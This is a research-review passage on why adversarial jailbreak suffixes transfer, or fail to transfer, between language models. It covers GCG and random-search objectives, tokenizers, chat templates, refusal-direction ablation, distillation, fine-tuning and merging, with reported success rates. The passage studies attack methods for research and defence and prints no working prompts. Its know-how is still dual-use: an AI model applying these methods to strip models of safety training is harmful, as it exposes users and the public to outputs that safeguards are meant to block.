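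They tested the argument by relaxing both demands. They relaxed the first by stating the desired opening in the prompt, so that the model had a written instruction to follow, and the second by scoring only the first two tokens of the target. They optimised each prompt on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on the standard set of 200, averaging over three runs. The results below are for prompts optimised on Llama-3-8B.

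| Objective | Llama-3-8B (source) | Average of seven targets | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.5% | 18.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Two tokens scored | 25.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Written instruction | 51.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 10.7% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 13.5% |

Average transfer rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, so how an attacker sets up the search clearly matters, but a better objective helped mostly against models with weak safety training. With both changes, the prompts succeeded on about 88% of requests to Qwen2-7B and Vicuna-7B, but on only 13.5% to GPT-4 and 10.7% to Gemma-7B. Prompts optimised on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 5.2% of requests to Llama-3-8B.

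The experiment is also weaker evidence about the cause than it appears from the averages. Scoring fewer tokens did not help on its own, and most of the gain came with the written instruction. An instruction to begin with a compliant sentence can jailbreak a model by itself, and Yang and colleagues did not test it without the optimised tokens. The instruction may have jailbroken the weaker models directly instead of steering the search towards prompts that work across models.

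A later experiment makes that concern more serious. Xiao and colleagues compared search strategies using the same kind of instruction, apparently for every attack. Suffixes from ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B succeeded on an average of 49% of requests to the five targets that both studies tested. The average for those targets was 27% in Yang and colleagues' experiments without the instruction. Other settings differed, including the number of optimised tokens, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

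The attack also became stronger on its source model, which complicates the explanation further. With Llama-3-8B as the source, the average success rate on the targets was 58% of the source rate before the changes and 59% afterwards, so the new prompts were no more transferable relative to their success on the source. With Llama-2-7B as the source, the same ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which fits the feasible-set argument better.

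Scoring fewer tokens may still have helped against a well-protected target once the instruction was in place. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose from 4.7% to 21.0%. But the 4.7% has a standard deviation of 8.1 points over three runs, so one run reached about 14% and the other two almost never succeeded. Three runs are too few to measure the size of such an effect.

Some transfers failed because the prompt confused the target model rather than triggering a refusal. In one example, GPT-4 responded to a GCG prompt by saying that the jumbled text made the request unclear, and Vicuna gave a similar response. Both models answered the request when it came with the prompt from the relaxed search. An attacker who counts only successes can't distinguish this confusion from a safety refusal.

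*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) also reports that changing the objective improved transfer from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in this case by giving more weight to tokens related to an answer's format. Format tokens can therefore help transfer in some cases, so the harm may come from requiring one model's particular format.

### Whether random search avoids the problem

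The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues already resembles the relaxed objective, because it scores only the first token of the answer and its template explicitly asks for the opening sentence. If the argument about feasible sets is right, its suffixes should be less tied to one model's wording and layout than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues tested the relaxed objective only with gradient-guided search.

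*TASO* (2025) offers some support for the role of the template. It compares suffix searches starting from a basic template with searches starting from an improved one. The improved template made the target opening more likely, and answers with that opening complied more often. These results measure how well an attack works, but not whether its suffix would work on another model.

The GPT-4 suffix also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which fits the inference, but it failed completely on Claude 3 Opus, so a one-token objective doesn't guarantee transfer. The template may also overfit. Because the attacker writes or chooses it to suit a particular model, it can exploit that model's tendencies just as a suffix can.

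Random search can also transfer without a hand-written template or a one-token target. The RAILS attack in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* makes random changes to a suffix and scores them against a whole opening phrase. Its loss adds a large penalty for every target token after the point where the model's output departs from the phrase, so the search has to get the early tokens right first. Suffixes optimised jointly on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12.2% to GPT-4 Turbo.

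These rates allow up to 20 suffixes per request, so a typical single suffix would do worse, and they appear to come from only 41 requests. Even so, they count against the idea that scoring a whole phrase is enough to prevent transfer. Using several source models may have offset that disadvantage, because a suffix that exploits a quirk of one model gains little on the others.

### Optimising for too long

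If a search finds widely shared weaknesses early and one model's quirks later, stopping sooner should help transfer. Shorter suffixes should also help, because they give the search less freedom to fit the source model. In the RAILS experiments, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model, Llama 2, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini, as overfitting would predict.

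Yang and colleagues found the opposite, with 100 optimised tokens doing better than 20 or 50. This may be because they fitted each prompt to 20 requests at once, and a long string is less likely to overfit to one request when it must also work on 19 others.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against transferred attacks, but it also tests whether GCG suffixes made for one request work on others. The researchers tried each of 15 suffixes, optimised on five models, on 29 new requests to Mistral-7B. Suffixes whose search had ended with a high loss (1.5 or more) succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the others. The researchers suspect that further optimisation fits a suffix to its original request, while a less optimised suffix stays more general.

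The evidence for this is thin. The published averages imply that only three of the 15 suffixes were in the high-loss group. One of the three worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. The suffixes also came from different models, and the same loss can correspond to different attack strengths on different models. A suffix that made little progress against well-protected Llama 3 might still be a strong attack on Mistral. The paper's discussion describes weakly and strongly optimised suffixes as transferring at comparable rates.

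In a second experiment with only one source model, high loss no longer gave an advantage. Wertheizer and colleagues optimised suffixes for ten requests on Mistral-7B, stopped the search after different numbers of steps, and tried each suffix on eight other requests.

| GCG steps | Average loss | Success on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
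| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

Running the search 50 times as long raised the number of successes only from 24 to 29 out of 80. The experiment reports no result for zero steps, so it isn't clear how much the first ten steps contributed. It also used only Mistral-7B, so it can't show whether longer optimisation harms transfer to a different model. Mistral-7B was unusually easy to attack compared with Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, where suffixes made for one request worked on fewer than 1% of other requests.

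Xiao and colleagues did test transfer between models when they compared many short searches with one long one. Their method, BOSS, runs ten searches of 30 steps, chooses four of the resulting suffixes and continues each for 50 steps, for a total of 500 steps, the same as the single long search. The table shows the results for suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B, with and without BOSS. I-GCG is the improved version of GCG by Jia and colleagues, and the guided search is the method with the relaxed objective.

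| Attack | Source, one long search | Source, BOSS | Average of seven targets, one long search | Average of seven targets, BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 66.8% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| Guided search | 64.3% | 82.7% | 59.1% | 71.6% |

Using short searches instead of one long search improved transfer for all three attacks, but it improved success on the source model even more. A simpler explanation than overfitting is that one long search often gets stuck at a local optimum. If the long search had mainly overfitted the source, the short searches should have done better on the targets without such a large gain on the source.

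Part of the gain came from how BOSS chooses its final suffix. It considers the average loss over the training requests, how many requests have a low loss, and how high the loss remains on the hardest half. When the researchers used the other two measures only during the search and chose the final suffix by average loss, GCG's average transfer was 57.0%. Using them for the final choice as well raised it to 69.7%. The suffix with the lowest average loss therefore does not always transfer best, even when the search has not gone on too long.

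BOSS also did better in a repeat with Yi-1.5-9B as the source, raising GCG's average transfer from 43.1% to 63.4%. According to a note with those results, the standard deviations are placeholders, so they don't reliably show how much the runs varied.

### Tokenizers and chat templates

Differences between tokenizers could also make transfer fail. If the source model's tokenizer splits "yellowriver" into "yellow" and "river", and the target model's tokenizer splits it into "yel", "lowri" and "ver", the target model receives a token sequence that the search never tested. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) finds that changing only how a request is split into tokens can change whether a model refuses it.

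The RAILS results suggest that tokenizer mismatch isn't the main problem, at least for OpenAI's models. Llama 3's tokenizer split the suffixes into almost exactly the same tokens as those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet suffixes optimised on Llama 3 alone succeeded on only 14.6% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2's tokenizer matches OpenAI's less closely, but suffixes optimised on Llama 2 did equally well on GPT-4 Turbo and better on GPT-3.5, where they succeeded on 68.3% of requests, compared with 51.2% for those optimised on Llama 3.

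*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* calls optimisation across tokenizers the key driver of transfer, because groups of source models with different tokenizers usually did better than single models. But the added models also differed in weights and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. When Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 in a group with Vicuna and Qwen, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, an increase of about four requests. Success fell from 82.9% to 61.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 51.2% to 41.5% on Gemini.

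In *SALSA*, Rajput and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that a suffix can still work after a change of tokenizer. They trained a small model on 1,686 GCG suffixes from Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.1 models to generate new ones. The generator represented all the training suffixes in Llama 2's vocabulary. Its own suffixes succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% to GPT-4o, where a request counted as a success if any of several sampled suffixes worked. The generator may have learned patterns common to the three families, but the experiment did not compare vocabularies, so it can't show how much a mismatch reduces transfer.

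A different chat template is another plausible cause of failed transfer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports an experiment on Gemma-2-2B that blocked the flow of information from GCG suffixes to the template tokens just before the answer. Nearly all successful jailbreaks then failed, even when the researchers forced the answer to begin with a compliant word. Copying the attention outputs at those tokens from successful prompts into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed.

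If a suffix works mainly by changing what the model computes at those few tokens, it might work less well on a model that has different tokens there. Layout can matter, since the GPT-4 suffix worked far more often on Claude 3 Haiku when the template's hand-written rules were moved to the system prompt, but that test left Claude's chat template unchanged. None of these studies reports a test that isolates the chat template by changing only the markers around the user's turn while keeping the model and suffix fixed.

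The 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models share a tokenizer and a chat template, yet the GCG suffixes that Lin and colleagues optimised on the 7B model failed on 98.6% of requests to the 13B model. Different tokenizers and templates may make transfer between families harder, but transfer can fail almost completely even when models share both.

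## Transfer and the internal similarity of models

Transfer can fail even between models that share a tokenizer and a chat template, so at least part of the cause must lie in the weights. Researchers have looked for it in the activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in this space that largely controls whether a model refuses.

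They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens just before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ a(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ a(bⱼ).

Here a(·) is the activation at one layer and one token position, h₁ to hₙ are the harmful instructions, and b₁ to bₘ are the harmless ones. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers tested the candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best switched refusal off and on while changing little else.

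To switch refusal off, they removed the part of every activation that lies along r. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂.

They added r to the activations at one layer to switch refusal on. In a toy model with two numbers per token, if harmful requests average (1.5, 2.0) and harmless ones average (0.5, 2.0), then r is the difference, (1.0, 0). Removing the component along r changes a harmful request's activation from (1.6, 2.0) to (0, 2.0). Adding r moves a typical harmless request from (0.5, 2.0) to (1.5, 2.0), the average for harmful requests.

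Removing the direction and adding it both worked on all 13 open chat models tested, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Models that had refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's harmful requests mostly complied once the direction was removed. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and Gemma-7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Some of the 13 models were trained with preference optimisation and others with only supervised fine-tuning, the difference Meade and colleagues used to explain transfer. Both kinds of training therefore produce such a direction, though one kind may make it harder for a suffix to suppress.

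Arditi and colleagues also examined a suffix that jailbreaks Qwen-1.8B. They added it to 128 harmful instructions and compared the activations with those for random suffixes of the same length. The activation along r stayed high with random suffixes, but the jailbreak suffix lowered it to about the level seen with harmless instructions. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. With the jailbreak suffix, the eight heads that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The effect was clear, but the experiment covered only one suffix on one model.

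Representing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of underspecified requests or of tasks the model can't do. But all 11 sets share a core of internal features, so one direction is still a reasonable summary for harmful requests.

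### Which suffixes work on new requests

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the link between suffixes and the refusal direction on a much larger scale. For each of four models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B), they ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

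Let a be the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix added. The researchers computed three numbers for each combination:

- the request's alignment with refusal, a · r;
- the suffix's push away from refusal, a · r − a′ · r;
- the sideways shift, which is the length of the change at right angles to r.

If a suffix moves the toy activation from (1.6, 2.0) to (0.4, 5.0), the alignment is 1.6, the push is 1.2 and the sideways shift is 3.0.

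A logistic regression then estimated how the odds of a jailbreak depend on each number when the other two are held constant. It accounted for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds when that number rises by one standard deviation, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | Alignment with refusal | Push | Sideways shift |
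|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen suffixes on Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) |

The push predicts success within every model. If a combination has a 10% chance of success, one standard deviation more push raises that chance to about 24% on Llama 3.2 and about 80% on Llama 2. The sideways shift has smaller effects, which are positive on some models and negative on others. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests explains less than 5% of the variation on every model.

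The coefficients for the push are weaker evidence about causes than their size suggests. For a given request, a larger push is the same thing as a weaker refusal signal after the suffix is added. The regression therefore shows that models comply more often when their refusal signal is weak, which is close to what the definition of r implies. It does confirm that successful suffixes work by weakening this signal, but it doesn't explain why one suffix weakens the signal on a new model and another fails to.

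Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with a large push, made 2,000 suffixes for 20 requests on Llama 3.2, and tried all of them on all 20 requests. The best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the two strongest settings lowered it to about 1%. Favouring the sideways shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. These gains are small, and the researchers picked the best settings after seeing the results. Ordinary GCG may already find most of the push it can, since a suffix usually has to suppress refusal to make a compliant opening likely. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show whether a larger push helps a suffix work on another.

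The test of transfer between models covered only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the three factors had much the same effects as they do within Qwen. For transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, successes were so rare that the regression could detect no effect of any factor, but this does not show that the factors have no effect.

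The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that Qwen is easier to jailbreak. Among the four models, suffixes also carried over to new requests most often on Qwen and least often on Llama 3.2. A search on a resistant model may also have to find stronger suffixes, but one pair of models isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Similarity as shared neighbours

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares whole models. It uses 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which give 380 source-target pairs.

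Comparing the activations of two models number by number would be meaningless, because each model arranges its space in its own way and the lists can differ in length. The researchers instead compared which prompts lie close together. They ran every model on the same 10,000 harmless prompts, took the activation at the last token about 80% of the way through the layers, and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Writing G_A and G_B for the sets of all prompt-and-neighbour links in models A and B, the similarity is

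|G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|,

the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

A small example uses four prompts, which ask for a pie recipe, a bread recipe, a poem about rain and a poem about snow, and links each prompt to its nearest neighbour. In model A, the two recipes are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two poems. Model B has the same links, except that the rain poem's nearest neighbour is the pie recipe. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 0.6. Rotating or uniformly stretching either model's space would not change this score, because each prompt would keep the same nearest neighbour.

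Angell and colleagues combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak styles to make 10,329 prompts. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. A prompt's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten answers. The prompt counts as a success on the target model if at least one of that model's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

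They measured transfer by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC tended to rise with the models' internal similarity. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

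"Strong transfer" here means that two models are weak against the same prompts, not that an attacker's prompt will probably work. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts work on the target, but they are the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC is 1 even though 99% of the prompts fail.

The 380 pairs amount to only 190 separate comparisons, because similarity is the same in both directions and the researchers averaged the AUROC over both. Averaging also hides any asymmetry like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Only six models have 14 billion parameters or more, so the clearer trend among these larger models is based on 15 comparisons, three of which pair one 70B Llama with another.

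The correlation by itself is little evidence of whether a suffix fitted to one model will work on another. The 33 prompt styles are mostly not optimised suffixes, and include role play, translation into other languages and encoded text. Styles that work on nearly every model, or on none, also make any two models look alike.

### Training a source model to resemble the target

In another experiment directly relevant to suffixes, Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target's answers, a process called distillation, and checked whether jailbreaks then transferred better. They used three pairs of models, each from two different families: Qwen-2.5-7B imitated Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B imitated Qwen-2.5-7B, and Qwen-2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B.

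The training data contained the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and none of its answers to harmful ones. To keep the source model's safety training intact, the researchers mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14. For the Gemma pair it went from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models shared about 59 of a prompt's 100 neighbours instead of about 44.

Transfer increased in all three pairs after distillation, as prompts from the fixed set that were strong on the source model scored higher on the target model than before. The researchers then ran GCG on the source models. The target text was an answer that the model had written with its refusal direction removed. Suffixes from the distilled models transferred better than those from the originals, regardless of the minimum strength the researchers required on the source model.

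This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation, because it compares each source model with its own earlier version, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model that imitates another's answers also learns how that model opens and formats them. Yang and colleagues argued that GCG wastes optimization on formatting tendencies that other models don't share, and distillation would remove some of that waste even if internal similarity made no difference. The timing also fits the similarity explanation only loosely, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while the gains in transfer followed a different course. The researchers suggest that measuring similarity at one layer misses part of the change. Training the same source models on a third model's answers would show whether the improvement is specific to the target.

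Under either explanation, an attacker could collect the training data by asking ordinary, harmless questions, which a provider has no reason to block with a safety filter.

### Models built on the same base

Distillation makes separate models more alike, but many models are alike from the start because their developers fine-tuned the same released model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open chat models on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

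The table shows how often GCG attacks succeeded on the fine-tuned models, averaged over the five versions. In the first column of results, the attacker ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned model. In the second, the attacker ran it on the original model and transferred the resulting prompt, which counted as a success only if it worked on both models. The third column shows results for prompts optimised jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B.

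| Original model | Direct attack | Transfer from the original | Transfer from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

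Prompts from a model's original usually did much better than prompts from other sources. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate comparison across sources. DeepSeek-7B is a small exception in the table, though the prompts in the last column had the advantage of two source models.

The most useful comparison is between the two Llama 2 sizes. The joint prompts worked on 40.2% of requests to the 7B fine-tunes and 0.6% of requests to the 13B fine-tunes. The 13B models are harder to attack in general, but prompts from the original 13B model still succeeded on its fine-tunes about 16 times as often as the joint prompts did. Sharing a developer, tokenizer and chat template therefore helped transfer much less than sharing weights.

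Even though the fine-tuned models started from the original's weights, GCG prompts transferred from the original were only between about a third and just over half as successful as a direct attack. The fine-tuning was light, a single pass over each dataset with a low learning rate, so many GCG prompts depend on details that a small change to the weights can disrupt.

A model's activations can partly predict which prompts will still work after fine-tuning. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the original model's activations, using results from four fine-tuned versions, to predict which prompts would work on the fifth. For Llama-2-7B, it was right about 75% of the time from roughly the fifteenth layer onwards. They then added this prediction to a GCG-style search, together with a second term that favours activations typical of successful jailbreaks. Success on the five Llama-2-7B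 versions rose from 21–27% to 52–65%. The second term may account for some of the gain, but the increase is far larger than that from adding the push to GCG's loss.

A version of this attack that mutates suffixes instead of using gradients did better still, and ordinary fine-tuning offered little protection from it. On Llama-2-7B, the transferred suffixes succeeded on 72% of requests after the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA, compared with 69% after full fine-tuning and 62% after further RLHF.

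Tan and colleagues also tested a defence in which the developer secretly reorders and rescales some of the original model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its output for any input. The mutation attack's success rate on the Llama-2-7B versions fell from 69.6% to 18.2%. Any prompt works exactly as well on the rearranged model as on the public one, so the drop must arise during fine-tuning. Rescaled weights respond differently to training, which probably makes the two models diverge.

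Merging is another way to build on a common base. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and Δₖ the change that fine-tuning on task k made to them. A merged model has weights

θ = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + … + α_KΔ_K,

where the numbers α set how much of each change to include. In Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, the attacker knows the base but not the merge. The attack alternates between improving a suffix on one merged model and changing the α values to find a merge that resists it. The resulting suffixes succeeded on between 61% and 89% of requests to merges of other fine-tuned models, depending on the base. Plain GCG prompts from the base succeeded on 11% to 24%.

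A search across many variants finds suffixes that work on nearly all of them, while a search on one model mostly doesn't. The suffixes were much less effective on merges from a different base. Zhe and colleagues attribute this to vulnerabilities tied to the base, but a different base usually also means a different tokenizer and chat template. The two studies share two researchers and five fine-tuning tasks, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

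### Same data, different weights

A fine-tuned model inherits both its base model's weights and the effects of the data used to train them. Chang and colleagues separated the two with their 150 small models, some of which came from the same pretraining run and some from different runs on the same data. They gave every model 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts and correlated how often each prompt got past different models' refusals, so two models with identical weaknesses would have a correlation of 1.

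| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and random seed, but a separate run | 0.844 |
| The same data, with a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

The second row comes from one dataset and the others are averages over 25. Sharing a training run mattered much more than sharing data, which made little difference. Even repeating a run with the same seed didn't reproduce its weaknesses, because tiny differences in how GPUs do arithmetic grow during training.

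Much of the 0.779 correlation between unrelated models reflects prompts that are strong or weak on every model, so it is weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than it appears. On one group of prompts, Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each jailbreak template and the general difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on another 67% of the time when both came from the same run, and 27% of the time when they came from different runs on the same data.

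These models have only a billion parameters, and the prompts are not optimised suffixes. A suffix search would probably make the differences larger, because it selects suffixes that work on one particular model. That would explain why the two Llama 2 sizes, which Meta pretrained separately, share so few GCG suffixes.

Refusal directions from separate runs can differ but still correspond once the models' internal spaces are aligned. In 12 of these models, removing the model's own refusal direction raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. The directions from different runs were almost at right angles, and removing another run's direction had no effect. After the researchers rotated one model's space to line up with the other's, the borrowed direction had 90% of the effect of the model's own. For one of the three runs, the alignment seems to have depended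 heavily on the chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

Two models can have a similar internal structure but orient it differently, like two maps of one town printed with different sides up. The same direction can then mean different things in each model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds this pattern across model architectures, where one model's refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to another's until a fitted transformation converts it. It also warns that such a transformation can make even a random direction look similar to the target model's refusal direction. Changes in behaviour, like those that Chang and colleagues measured, are therefore better evidence than a match between directions.

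Each model converts tokens into its own internal numbers, so attacks that work directly on those numbers should fail on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed to the model in place of token embeddings, did not transfer between language models even when the lists had the same length, whereas jailbreaks written as text can. A suffix consists of real tokens, so it can transfer in principle, but the search chose those tokens only for their effect on the source model.

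### Shared weaknesses or overfitted suffixes

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, rather than quirks of individual models. Lin and colleagues conclude that suffixes overfit their source model. Both can be right, because a suffix's effect can come partly from features that many models share and partly from details of one model.

Suppose a suffix raises the logprob of "Banana" by 4.0 on the source model. The same suffix might raise it by 3.0 on a fine-tuned version of the source, 2.0 on a similar model and 0.5 on a dissimilar one. Whether the attack works then depends on the gain required on each target. It would succeed on all three if they were weakly protected and required a gain of only 0.4, but on none of them if they required 3.5.

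This account fits several results that neither conclusion explains alone. Suffixes fail less often on fine-tuned versions of the source than on unrelated models, so they don't depend only on the source's quirks. Yet light fine-tuning cut GCG's success by at least half in most cases, which it should not have done if suffixes depended only on representations that similar models share. The targets' resistance must also matter, because similarity doesn't explain two other results. Suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen more easily than back, although similarity is the same in both directions, and Lin and colleagues' Llama 2 suffixes worked far better on Vicuna and Mistral models than on the larger Llama 2.

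Neither side's data fully cover the cases that the other's claim is about. The 20-model comparison shows that similar models tend to be weak against the same ready-made jailbreaks, but only the distillation experiment tested optimised suffixes, and it used just three pairs. Lin and colleagues studied GCG suffixes, but their token measurements came from one request. A suffix may also lose influence on a new model because that model is better protected.

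*JailBound* (2026) reports the transfer of jailbreak prompts from Qwen2.5-14B to models released up to 2026. The prompts succeeded on an average of 48% of requests to ten other Qwen models, 35% to four Llama models and about 33% to two small Gemma models. But they succeeded more often on the smallest Llama model (50%) than on six of the ten Qwen models. *JailBound* cautions that these figures don't show that family similarity causes better transfer.

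None of these studies used random search guided by logprobs. The suffixes it finds probably also work by suppressing the refusal direction, since they too make a compliant opening likely, but the hand-written template may partly suppress it before the search begins. The suffix would then need to add less suppression, and how well a prompt transfers would depend more on how the new model responds to the template.
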